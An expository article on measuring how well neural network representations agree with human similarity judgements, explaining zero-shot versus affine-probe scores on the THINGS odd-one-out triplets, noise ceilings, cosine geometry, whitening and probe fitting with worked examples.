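# Zero-shot and affinely probed alignment: testing whether human-like concepts are already present in a model's representations

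## Human similarity judgements and the question the two scores answer

Representational alignment is the degree to which an artificial neural network and people agree about which things are alike. A network trained on photographs turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and two pictures count as similar when their lists are similar. People show what they find similar when they group a cat with a dog rather than with a candelabra. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and neuroscience compare the network's similarities with people's. Some want to know whether computer vision systems sort the world by the distinctions their users rely on, and others want to know whether such systems can serve as models of human vision.

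The comparison can miss information that a network holds. Suppose a network processes three photographs: a dog in a kitchen, a toaster in a kitchen and a cat on a lawn. The lists for the dog and the toaster may be the closest because the backgrounds match, and almost everyone would disagree with that grouping. Yet the same lists may record quite accurately which of the three things are alive. That information counts for less than the kitchen when all the numbers are combined into one measure of similarity, so the measure alone cannot distinguish this network from one that holds no information about living things.

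Researchers therefore report two scores. Zero-shot alignment measures how well the network's unadjusted numbers agree with human judgements. For probed alignment, researchers first use a set of human judgements to fit a simple map that can stretch, shrink and mix the numbers. They then measure agreement on objects that were not used in the fit. The gain is the probed score minus the zero-shot score.

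In *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) give the reasoning behind the second score. They found that Stable Diffusion, a family of systems that generate images from text, had rather low raw agreement with people given how well it draws. They argue that poor alignment does not show that the relevant concepts are missing, because earlier work had found that a linear map can raise the score drastically. Raw agreement requires a network to encode a distinction and also to give it roughly the weight that people do. A low zero-shot score may come from a failure of either, and the fitted map corrects the weights without changing the encoding. This argument shows only that the concepts may be present, and only the probe can supply evidence that they are. A low probed score does not rule them out, since Linhardt and colleagues allow that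 a more flexible map might extract what a linear one cannot.

### Representations and two ways of comparing them

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer below, using weights set by training, and passes on one number, called its activation. The representation of an image at a given layer is the vector (the ordered list) of all the activations that the image produces there, so each image has one representation per layer. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, used vectors of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers from the last hidden layers of four image classifiers.

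Two measures of similarity recur in this literature, the inner product and cosine similarity. The inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it can be large just because the vectors are long. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing the inner product by the product of the vectors' lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

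In the kitchen example, two numbers can describe each image. The first represents the setting (positive for a kitchen, negative for outdoors) and the second represents life (positive for living things, negative for the rest). The dog is (4, 1), the toaster (4, −1) and the cat (−4, 1). The inner product of dog and toaster is 4 × 4 + 1 × (−1) = 15, each vector has length √17, and the cosine is 15/17, or 0.88. We now multiply the first number of every image by 0.1 and leave the second unchanged.

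| Pair | Cosine, raw | Cosine, setting shrunk to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| dog, toaster | 0.88 | −0.72 |
| dog, cat | −0.88 | 0.72 |
| toaster, cat | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the raw representation, the dog and the toaster are the closest pair, so the cat is the odd one out. After the change, the toaster is the odd one out. The change adds no information about life, because it leaves the second number untouched. In a real network, such a distinction is usually spread over many units, so the map has to mix numbers as well as rescale them. It takes the form Wx + b, where x is the representation, W is a square matrix of weights, and b is a bias vector that shifts every image's representation by the same amount. This is an affine map, and when used this way it is called an affine probe.

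### The THINGS triplets

Most of the human judgements come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts and 26,107 photographs. Its compilers chose the concepts to represent the concrete, nameable things of American English. The similarity task uses one photograph per object. A participant sees three photographs side by side, without captions, and clicks on the one least like the other two, which also identifies the most similar pair. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, told participants to concentrate on the object but gave no criteria for choosing the odd one out. The median response time was just under three seconds.

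Psychologists have used the triplet task for decades. Unlike a rating task, it doesn't require participants to agree on what a "7 out of 10" means. The third object also supplies a context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019), the first account of these data, gives the example of a tomato. People may pair it with milk when the third picture shows a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when the third shows wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. When the other two objects are a lipstick and a rock, people can pair the tomato with the lipstick because of its colour, or with the rock because both make good projectiles. Showing an object with randomly chosen others therefore brings out many ways in which it can resemble them, and the experimenter doesn't have to list these beforehand.

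The first release contains 1.46 million responses from 5,301 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, of which this release covers about 0.14%. *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the first release, calls the approach a gambit that works if people's concepts vary along far fewer than 1,854 dimensions, because a small sample can then determine those dimensions.

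Hebart and colleagues later enlarged the set by gathering 5.5 million choices from 14,025 workers. They discarded about 15% of the choices because they came from people who answered implausibly fast, clicked in repetitive patterns or gave more than three different ages. The second release, which contains the first, has 4.70 million responses from 12,340 participants. It still covers less than half a percent of all triplets, but it covers pairs much better than the first release, with every pair of objects in at least one triplet and the average pair in about eight. The larger set is still the usual benchmark. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026), for instance, uses it to test a new method for finding dimensions in similarity data.

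In the triplet task, the researcher computes the similarity between the network's representations of each pair of images. The network's odd one out is the image left out of the most similar pair. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which the human participant chose the same image.

### Chance and the noise ceiling

Random guessing scores 33.3%, and the highest possible score is well below 100% because people disagree. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra as the odd one out from cat, dog and candelabra, but people might choose different items from knife, table and candelabra. When two participants answer the same triplet differently, a single prediction can't match both.

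To find the highest accuracy any model could reach, Hebart's group showed each of 1,000 randomly chosen triplets to many people. The best possible strategy is to predict the most common answer for each triplet. If 15 of 25 people pick the same item, this strategy is right 60% of the time. The noise ceiling is the average of these percentages over all the repeated triplets. Zheng and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 67.3% from the 614 triplets that still had at least 20 answers after quality control. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) uses the now-standard figure of 67.22% (± 1.04 points), based on 25 responses per triplet.

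A majority share computed from few answers tends to be too high, because one option will come out ahead by chance. To avoid this, Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, took 30 participants' answers to the same 1,000 triplets, removed one response at a time, and checked whether it matched the majority vote of the other 29. Averaged over all participants, this gives a ceiling of 67.8%. Hebart and colleagues estimated ceilings of 67.67%, 68.74% and 68.91% from three batches of repeated triplets. The ceiling is thus known to within a point or two, which is precise enough for interpreting the scores. An accuracy of 50% is about halfway between chance and the ceiling.

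Hebart and colleagues also showed some triplets twice to the same person, 16 to 20 trials apart, and estimated a ceiling of 86.34% for predicting a person's choices from their own earlier ones. Memory of the earlier answer probably inflates that number, and they treat it as an upper bound. Even so, the gap between 67% and 86% suggests that much of the "noise" consists of stable differences between people. A model that reached the 67% ceiling on the THINGS triplets would match the collective judgement of American online workers, but might still predict any one worker's choices poorly.

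### Arranging pictures, and comparing tables

A second kind of human data comes from the multi-arrangement task, in which participants drag images around a screen until the distances between them reflect how similar they find them. Muttenthaler and colleagues use two such collections, each with 20 participants. One covers 118 natural images. The other has two sets of 144 images, each with three pictures for each of 48 object categories, and they report results for one set. These collections are much smaller than THINGS, but every image is compared with every other, and the judgements are graded, whereas a triplet gives only a choice.

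Nobody picks an odd one out in this task, so it needs a different score. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two tables, one made from the human data and one from the network's representations. Each table has one entry for each pair of images, or 6,903 entries for 118 images. Muttenthaler and colleagues use a rank correlation, which measures only whether the pairs that people find more similar are also more similar in the network. RSA doesn't require researchers to match individual units in the network with anything in the human data. This made it attractive to neuroscientists. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, could use it to compare models with anywhere from 99 to 2.9 million units.

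### VICE: a stand-in for human concepts

Accuracies and correlations give a total without saying which distinctions people were using. To recover those, Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, infer a set of dimensions from the triplet choices alone. The name stands for Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings. The method never touches the photographs. It gives each object a vector of unknown values, takes the inner product S(a, b) as the similarity of objects a and b, and models the probability that a participant pairs a with b when c is the third object as

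exp S(a, b) / [exp S(a, b) + exp S(a, c) + exp S(b, c)].

The more one pair's similarity exceeds that of the other two, the more certain the choice becomes. The fitting procedure searches for values that make the recorded choices probable.

Two constraints make the dimensions easier to interpret. Values cannot be negative, so each one measures how much of a property an object has, and one property cannot cancel another. A prior also pulls most values towards zero, since most objects lack most properties. The method estimates the uncertainty of each value, uses it to count the objects that clearly have each property, and drops any dimension with five or fewer such objects. The remaining dimensions for THINGS seem to capture categories, functions, materials or structure, and colours. People assigned these labels afterwards by looking at the highest-scoring objects.

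VICE predicts 63.8% of held-out choices, against an estimated ceiling of 67.3%, so its dimensions account for most of what is predictable in the crowd's behaviour. This is why they are used as a stand-in for human concepts. The version in most alignment studies has 45 dimensions, but this is not a count of the concepts people have. Twenty runs from different random starting points gave 44 on average. SPoSE, an earlier method of the same type, found 49 dimensions in the first release of the triplets and 66 in the second, and *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports 68 human dimensions using the VICE procedure. With more data, broad dimensions split into finer ones, as Hebart and colleagues found for a dimension that mixed "plant-related" and "green". The method also assumes that all participants share one mental representation,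 which is in tension with the 86% figure above.

Another limitation, which matters more for the study of networks, is that VICE has values only for objects that appeared in its training triplets. It cannot make predictions for a new photograph because it has no way to compute an object's dimensions from pixels. A neural network can process any image, and an affine probe on top of it yields a prediction. The probe can therefore be tested on objects that were not in its training data, which is not possible with VICE.

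### Where the two-score comparison came from

Scoring a model as it stands and again after a fit predates the THINGS triplets. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared 37 model representations with activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, using brain scans from people and cell recordings from monkeys. Activity there sharply separates animate from inanimate things. None of the unmodified models fully reproduced the pattern, although a deep network trained on labelled photographs came closest. The researchers then reweighted the model features (stretching or squeezing the space along its existing axes) and remixed them into new combinations, which they describe as "general affine transformations". After remixing and reweighting, the deep network's features explained the human data as fully as the noise allowed. The fitting and test images did not overlap.

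Kriegeskorte's group later named the two comparisons in *Fixed versus mixed RSA* (Khaligh-Razavi, Henriksson and colleagues, 2017). The paper treats a model's original feature space as one specific hypothesis about the brain and all linear transformations of that space as a family of hypotheses, and it recommends testing both. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* explains the idea behind the mixed comparison, which is that networks may contain all the right features but combine them improperly. It also questions the evidence. The mixed comparison reached the noise ceiling in one object-processing region, but that ceiling was a correlation of just under 0.2, which leaves less than 4% of the variance to explain, so reaching it is weak support. The THINGS triplets, with a ceiling at twice the level of chance, are a more demanding test.

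Psychologists arrived at the same two scores for a different reason. They had long inferred mental representations from similarity judgements, but only for the few stimuli that an experiment could cover, and Peterson and colleagues wanted to use neural networks to study more. They collected ten similarity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, for every pair of images within six sets of 120 (animals, fruits, furniture and so on), and correlated the ratings with inner products of network activations. The raw representations predicted the ratings fairly well but lacked the neat taxonomic clusters in the human data. Fitting a separate weight to each feature roughly doubled the variance explained and recovered most of the clusters. Peterson and colleagues compare the weights to attention. Someone judging only fruit will attend to differences that hardly matter when choosing between fruit and furniture,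 and training a network to distinguish a thousand kinds of object doesn't tune its feature weights to either task.

Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the comparison to the THINGS triplets in 2022, using the names "zero-shot" and "probing". They used a full square matrix instead of one weight per feature. Linhardt and colleagues used the version with an added bias vector.

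## Scoring a representation without changing it

The zero-shot score uses the representation exactly as the network produces it. Muttenthaler and colleagues compute it on the THINGS triplets in four steps:

1. Run the three photographs of a triplet through the network and record one vector for each at a chosen layer.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of each of the three pairs.
3. Take the pair with the highest cosine as the most similar pair. The remaining image is the model's odd one out.
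4. Compare it with the image that the participant clicked on.

The score is the odd-one-out accuracy over all triplets. The procedure has no parameters to fit, so researchers don't need to hold back any triplets for testing.

This example applies the steps to the two kitchen photographs and the cat on the lawn, with slightly smaller numbers than before. The first axis is again the background, and the second is animacy, or whether the thing is alive. The dog is at (3, 1), the cat at (−3, 1) and the toaster at (3, −1), so each vector has length √10.

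| Pair | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| dog, toaster | 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8 | 0.8 |
| dog, cat | 3 × (−3) + 1 × 1 = −8 | −0.8 |
| cat, toaster | (−3) × 3 + 1 × (−1) = −10 | −1 |

The dog and the toaster form the closest pair, so the model's odd one out is the cat. People choose the toaster, so the triplet counts as one error.

Accuracy ignores how far apart the cosines are, so a near miss counts the same as a wide one. The size of that gap may not hold much useful information anyway. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) ran a raw-cosine test on 32 language models, using 2,539 triplets in which people had chosen which of two terms was closer in meaning to a third. The gap between the models' cosines for the two terms correlated only weakly, below 0.4, with how much people agreed on the choice.

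A cosine also depends on only two images. The dog and the toaster score 0.8 whatever the third picture shows, whereas people change their criterion with the context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. The paper's model with fixed similarities groups the cart with the canoe, as vehicles, and picks the dog as the odd one out. With a picture of a deer as context, people pick the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals. No fixed set of similarities can give both answers. On the THINGS triplets this limit matters little, since VICE also assigns fixed similarities and comes within four points of the noise ceiling.

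### Choices that move the score

Two researchers can follow the four steps on the same network and get different scores. One reason is that they may measure similarity differently. In the example, the vectors are equally long, so cosine and the inner product both pick the cat. When lengths differ, an image with a long vector has a large inner product with everything that lies in roughly its direction, so it is rarely the odd one out. Muttenthaler's group found that cosine did as well as the inner product or better for nearly every network. Born and colleagues also divide by the length, citing earlier work which indicated that length doesn't help identify an object's category.

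The score also depends on the layer, which Muttenthaler's group chose by type of network. For networks trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, the group scored both the penultimate layer and the logits (the final scores, one per category) and reported the better result. For self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled photographs, it used the layer just before the projection head, a small attachment used in training. For networks trained on images with captions, it used the space in which training compares the two. Earlier layers scored lower in the networks the group checked. Reporting the better of two layers slightly favours the ImageNet classifiers, because the other networks were scored on only one. *Cat, Rat, Meow* goes further and reports the best of all layers for each language model.

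A third choice is pooling, which combines a model's many vectors into one. A transformer, the usual design for language models and a common one for vision, produces a vector for every token (a fragment of a sentence) or patch of an image, and the way these are pooled can change the score greatly. *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports results for BERT, a language model from 2018, on the STS benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The rank correlation between cosines and ratings is 0.17 for the vector of a summary token, 0.46 for the average over all tokens, and 0.59 for an average that combines the first and last layers. All three scores come from the same network with the same weights, but someone who had tried only the summary token might have concluded that BERT encodes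 little about what sentences mean. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) also found that averaging worked better than the summary token, in experiments with four models and seven datasets.

### Which changes leave the score alone

Only some changes to a representation can affect the score. The table shows two that can't and two that can, applied one at a time to the dog, the cat and the toaster. The first row gives the cosines before any change.

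| Change made to every image | dog, toaster | dog, cat | cat, toaster | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | −0.80 | −1.00 | cat |
| rotate by 45 degrees | 0.80 | −0.80 | −1.00 | cat |
| multiply both axes by 10 | 0.80 | −0.80 | −1.00 | cat |
| double the animacy axis | 0.38 | −0.38 | −1.00 | cat |
| subtract 6 on the background axis | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.91 | toaster |

Rotating the representation leaves all angles unchanged, so the score stays the same even though neither axis stands for animacy alone afterwards. The score therefore doesn't depend on whether one unit carries a concept or many units share it. Multiplying everything by the same number changes only the lengths, which cosine ignores, but stretching a single axis changes the angles and so can change the score.

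In the last row, subtracting 6 puts the dog at (−3, 1), the cat at (−9, 1) and the toaster at (−3, −1). From the new origin, the dog and the cat lie in nearly the same direction, so the model's choice now matches people's. The shift added no information about animals, and the match is an accident of where the origin landed. Adding 10 on the animacy axis instead leaves the cat as the odd one out. Such shifts don't change straight-line distances, which don't depend on the origin.

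Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify common measurements by which transformations leave them unchanged. Rotation preserves distances, but rescaling does not. Both preserve angles, but a general invertible linear map (one that can be undone) may not. Every such map preserves the number of dimensions that the centred data span. They also note that centring can remove the dependence on the origin. Centring subtracts the average vector of a collection from every vector in it, so any constant that was added to all of them cancels. The score then depends on the collection. If the three photographs are the whole collection, the cosines become 0.61, −0.88 and −0.91, and the cat is still the odd one out.

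Representational similarity analysis often uses a different kind of centring. For the multi-arrangement data, Muttenthaler's group replaced cosine with the Pearson correlation between two images' vectors, which is the cosine after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own entries. This removes a constant added to every unit, but not an arbitrary shift of the origin, and rotating the representation can change the correlation. The raw scores on the two kinds of human data therefore use slightly different measures of similarity.

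### How much of the raw geometry is arbitrary

Stretching an axis changes the score, but the next layer can often compensate so that the network behaves the same. That layer multiplies the representation x by a matrix M. If an invertible matrix A changes x to Ax, and the next layer uses MA⁻¹ in place of M, the result is still MA⁻¹Ax = Mx. Suppose the next layer in the example uses the animacy axis to classify things as alive or not. Doubling the axis and halving its weight leaves every classification unchanged, but lowers the cosine of dog and toaster from 0.80 to 0.38. Stretching the axis by any factor above three would make the toaster the odd one out.

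The earlier layers must be able to produce the changed vector, which limits this freedom. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The preceding layer can rescale each of these units by its own positive factor, but it can't mix them freely. This rescaling is enough to change a cosine.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) make the argument for the last step of a language model in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The model turns the text so far into a vector λ and has a vector γ for each word it might produce next. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ). Replacing every γ with Aγ + β, and λ with the inverse transpose of A times λ, adds the same amount to every word's inner product, where A is any invertible matrix and β is any constant vector. This amount cancels when the probabilities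 are scaled to add up to one. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it does not favor one version over another. An image classifier ends in the same way, with a vector for each category instead of each word. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same freedom to transform the vectors without changing the probabilities.

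Park's group concludes that an inner product needs a justification from outside the training objective. They propose that concepts which can vary independently, such as language (English or French) and gender (male or female), should lie at right angles. With a further assumption about how concepts are distributed over the vocabulary, this leads to a family of inner products. The one they use amounts to whitening, which rescales the space so that the word vectors vary equally in all directions. They admit that they have no principle for choosing it over the others. Under this inner product, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply, reports that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Random directions in a space with thousands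 of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, so the result is weak evidence for this particular inner product. This objection doesn't affect the argument that training doesn't select an inner product.

Training details that nobody chose for their effect on similarity can affect how arbitrary the cosines are. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show this for linear recommender models, which predict what a user will like from the inner product of a user vector and an item vector. Training usually includes a penalty on large numbers. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices, multiplying any dimension of the user vectors by a constant and dividing the same dimension of the item vectors by it changes the cosines between items but not the predictions or the penalty. When there are as many dimensions as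 items, one choice of constants makes the cosine between every two different items exactly zero.

If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the scaling is fixed and the cosines are unique. Steck's group leaves open whether these cosines are the best measure of meaning. Their algebra covers only linear models, but they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks because different layers may be subject to different penalties. In line with this expectation, Muttenthaler's group found that image networks with the same architecture but different training objectives had substantially different zero-shot scores.

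Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network's geometry is a fact about that network, even if networks with other geometries could have done the same job. They argue that researchers should show that the geometry recurs across training runs before they attribute it to anything more general. They add that how much the geometry can change without affecting the network's output depends on where one reads the network. Standard transformer attention multiplies one token's query vector by another's key vector, so any invertible matrix can be applied to the keys without changing the result, provided the queries are transformed to compensate. Cosines between keys therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of matrix. The same change does not affect the main stream of activations that runs through the layers.

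In practice, raw cosines often work. In most of the model families in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, the best layer matched the human majority's choice on 77% to 82% of the word triplets, compared with 50% for guessing and 82% for the average person. An arbitrary geometry would be unlikely to do that by chance. But the four Qwen-2.5 models scored only 66% to 67% after their initial training, and 78% to 80% after further training to follow instructions. We can't tell from the raw score whether that further training added knowledge of word meanings or rescaled what was already there. A high zero-shot score is therefore good evidence of human-like structure, but a low score is weaker evidence against it, because it may reflect a scaling that doesn't affect the network's outputs.

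### CLIP, where training does use cosine

One remedy that Steck and colleagues suggest is to train with cosine similarity. CLIP, a family of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, does this. Training raises the cosine between an image and its own caption and lowers the cosine between the image and other captions. A later layer can no longer compensate for a stretch, because a stretch changes the cosines that training optimises. Given enough varied images and captions, the only linear changes that preserve all the image-caption cosines are rotations, reflections and a common rescaling. The cosines between CLIP's images are therefore well defined. The triplet task uses these cosines, but the training objective never compares one image with another.

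Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross the Gap* that this makes CLIP poorly suited to comparing images directly. They tested CLIP on retrieval, which means finding the images most like a given image or the texts most like a given text. Results improved on more than fifteen datasets when they converted one side of the comparison into the other medium, so that CLIP compared an image with a text. Classification, which normally compares images with texts, got worse when they changed it to a comparison within one medium. Adding a term for such comparisons to the training objective reduced the problem.

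*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) re-examines the earlier evidence for this diagnosis: the statistics of the cosines, the separate clustering of images and texts, and the better retrieval results from text-based substitutes. The clustering is weak evidence about odd-one-out accuracy, because all images can be close together and far from all texts while the similarities among any three images are still in the right order. The retrieval results are more relevant because they concern how images rank, although they are scored against the datasets' labels rather than people's similarity judgements.

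On the THINGS triplets, the large CLIP model ViT-L/14 has a raw score of 46.7%, while AlexNet, a much older and weaker classifier, scores 50.5%. It seems unlikely that AlexNet encodes more human-like object concepts than CLIP, so the raw geometry probably doesn't faithfully reflect what a network encodes.

### Corrections that need no human labels

Some of the distortion in a raw score is visible without human data. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four language models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each of which represents a word with 768 numbers. In two late layers of XLNet, one of those numbers supplied over 99% of the average cosine between randomly chosen words. In the last layer, the dominant number averaged 180 and the others about −0.08, so the origin was far from the data along one axis. Removing that dimension almost completely changed which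 words counted as similar. Cosines computed from the other 767 explained 2.8% of the variance in the original ones, compared with 4.6% in BERT's next-to-last layer.

Setting the dominant dimensions to zero hardly changed the word predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. Cosine similarity in these layers therefore mostly reflected dimensions that had little effect on their predictions. The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

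The remedy was standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings on four sets of word pairs, and standardisation raised the agreement in almost every layer of every model. Subtracting the mean alone didn't help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also vary far more than the rest. Earlier researchers had seen agreement with human ratings collapse in the final layers and inferred that those layers were specialised for the training task. After standardisation, cosines from the late layers matched human ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, or better, so the raw cosines had hidden information about word meaning that was already there.

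Whitening also removes correlations between dimensions. Su and colleagues subtract the mean and compute the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the dimensions vary together. They factor it as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are directions along which the data are uncorrelated and Λ holds the variance along each. Multiplying the centred vectors by UΛ^(−1/2) rotates them onto those directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so the variance is the same in every direction. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings, times 100, for the smaller version of BERT on the STS benchmark and on SICK-R, another set of rated sentence pairs.

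| Sentence vectors | STS benchmark | SICK-R |
|---|---|---|
| unmodified | 59.0 | 63.8 |
| whitened, mean and covariance from other sentences | 68.2 | 63.6 |
| whitened, mean and covariance from the test sentences | 71.3 | 60.6 |

Whitening, which used no ratings, raised scores on the STS benchmark by 9 to 12 points but left scores on SICK-R unchanged or lowered them. Equalising all directions also magnifies those that hold only noise and removes any advantage that meaningful directions had. The gain on the STS benchmark was only 1 to 3 points for a version of BERT already trained on labelled sentence pairs to produce comparable vectors, as one would expect if whitening mainly corrects a badly scaled geometry.

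These results are five years old and come from language models that are weak by today's standards, but whitening is still in use. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitens embeddings to choose training data for language models, a task that involves no human similarity ratings. Results on sentences also don't settle how much whitening would help with photographs. The THINGS triplets use only 1,854 images, while the last hidden layer of some classifiers has 4,096 units. Once centred, the vectors of 1,854 images span at most 1,853 dimensions. If they span that many, whitening all of those dimensions makes every pair of images equally similar and leaves nothing to score. A researcher would have to estimate the covariance from a larger set of photographs or keep only the directions with the most variance. Su's group kept only those directions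 with BERT, reducing its embeddings from 768 dimensions to 256 without lowering its score on the STS benchmark.

The same thing happens on a small scale with the dog, the cat and the toaster. Whitening these three pictures alone makes all three cosines −0.5, so the example needs a fourth photograph, of a wheelbarrow on a lawn at (−3, −1). The variance is now 9 along the background axis and 1 along the animacy axis, so whitening divides the background coordinate by 3. The dog moves to (1, 1), the cat to (−1, 1) and the toaster to (1, −1). The dog's cosine with both the toaster and the cat is now 0. Whitening has removed the advantage of the background, but it hasn't made the dog more similar to the cat than to the toaster. Nothing in the photographs indicates that people care more about animacy, so that information has to come from human choices.

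## Fitting the weight matrix and the bias

An affine probe learns from the triplets which directions in a representation matter to people. It replaces each representation x with Wx + b, and fitting finds the W and b that make the recorded human choices most probable. The network stays frozen, so each photograph produces the same activations as in the zero-shot test.

### The objective

Accuracy is a poor guide for this search. Changing one entry of W by a thousandth usually leaves every odd one out as it was, so the accuracy doesn't show which way to go. Probabilities respond to every change. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore use the same choice formula as VICE, with similarities that come from the network. For images i, j and k, the probability that a person picks k as the odd one out is

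p(k is odd) = exp S(i, j) / [exp S(i, j) + exp S(i, k) + exp S(j, k)].

Here S(i, j) = (Wxᵢ + b)ᵀ(Wxⱼ + b), the inner product of the two transformed representations. A formula of this type, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to one, is called a softmax. The fit looks for the W and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ log p(the participant's choice) + λ‖W‖².

The sum runs over the n triplets used for fitting. Each triplet contributes 0 if the model gave the participant's choice a probability of 1, 1.10 if it gave all three images equal probability, and 4.6 if it gave the chosen image a probability of 1%. The average of these terms is the negative log-likelihood. The second part is the Frobenius penalty, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the fit to the human choices.

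The log-likelihood also accounts for disagreement between people. If 60% of people would pick the table from a triplet, 30% the knife and 10% the candelabra, the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts those shares. However, most THINGS triplets have only one answer, so the fit uses a target probability of 100% for the chosen object. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) replaces the single answer with estimated probabilities for all three objects. The resulting map predicts human uncertainty better than a similar one fitted to single answers.

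Published versions of the objective differ. In 2022, Muttenthaler's group fitted W alone. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues added b in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) and called the result the naive transform. Linhardt and colleagues also fit both W and b, but their formula puts cosines into the softmax instead of inner products. Since cosines lie between −1 and 1, this model cannot give any choice a probability above 0.79, however obvious the triplet. Multiplying W and b by the same number also leaves every cosine unchanged, so shrinking both together lowers the penalty without worsening the fit.

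### The dog, the cat and the toaster after a fit

In the earlier example, the dog was at (3, 1), the cat at (−3, 1) and the toaster at (3, −1), with the background on the first axis and animacy on the second. Suppose b is zero and W is diag(0.2, 2), which multiplies the first coordinate by 0.2 and the second by 2. The dog moves to (0.6, 2), the cat to (−0.6, 2) and the toaster to (0.6, −2).

| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Inner product, raw | Inner product, fitted | Cosine, fitted | Probability, fitted |
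|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | toaster | −8 | 3.64 | 0.835 | 0.9990 |
| dog, toaster | cat | 8 | −3.64 | −0.835 | 0.0007 |
| cat, toaster | dog | −10 | −4.36 | −1.000 | 0.0003 |

After the fit, the toaster is the odd one out, as it is for people. With the raw inner products, the softmax would have given that choice a probability of about one in nine million, for a loss of 16, and the fit reduces that loss to 0.001.

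A real fit reaches such a matrix in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a single triplet, a step raises the similarity of the pair that the participant kept together and lowers the similarity of the pairs that the model rates as more similar. Suppose W starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the representations unchanged. The dog and the toaster are then the most similar pair in the model, but the participant kept the dog and the cat together. On the background axis, the product of the coordinates is 3 × (−3) = −9 for the dog and the cat and 3 × 3 = 9 for the dog and the toaster, a difference of −18. On the animacy axis, the products are 1 and −1, a difference of 2. The first step therefore reduces the weight on the background and increases the weight on animacy. Over many triplets, the fit reduces the weight on directions that the model relies on more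 than people do and increases the weight on those it relies on less.

One triplet does not fully determine W, because any relative stretch of animacy above the factor of three found earlier gives the same odd one out. The overall size of W also sets how confident the predictions are. Halving it to diag(0.1, 1) lowers the probability of the chosen item from 0.999 to 0.77 without changing the cosines or the choice. With this triplet alone and no penalty, the fit would enlarge W without limit, because a larger W always brings the probability closer to one. On real data, disagreement between participants prevents this unlimited growth.

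### What the matrix can change

Setting b to zero and multiplying out the similarity gives

(Wxᵢ)ᵀ(Wxⱼ) = xᵢᵀWᵀWxⱼ = xᵢᵀMxⱼ, with M = WᵀW.

W affects the predictions only through M. For any rotation Q, QᵀQ is the identity, so replacing W with QW gives WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW = M. The Frobenius penalty is also the same for W and QW, because the sum of the squared entries of W equals the sum of the diagonal entries of M. The human choices can therefore determine W only up to a rotation. A single row of a fitted W has no meaning of its own, so no row can be read as an "animal row" or a "food row".

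The probe learns a new way of measuring similarity. Choosing an M of this form means choosing a set of perpendicular directions and giving each a weight of zero or more. The raw inner product gives every direction a weight of one. Whitening is another special case, in which M is the inverse covariance matrix and the photographs alone determine the weights. Park's group argued that an inner product needs justification from outside the network's training objective, and human choices can provide it.

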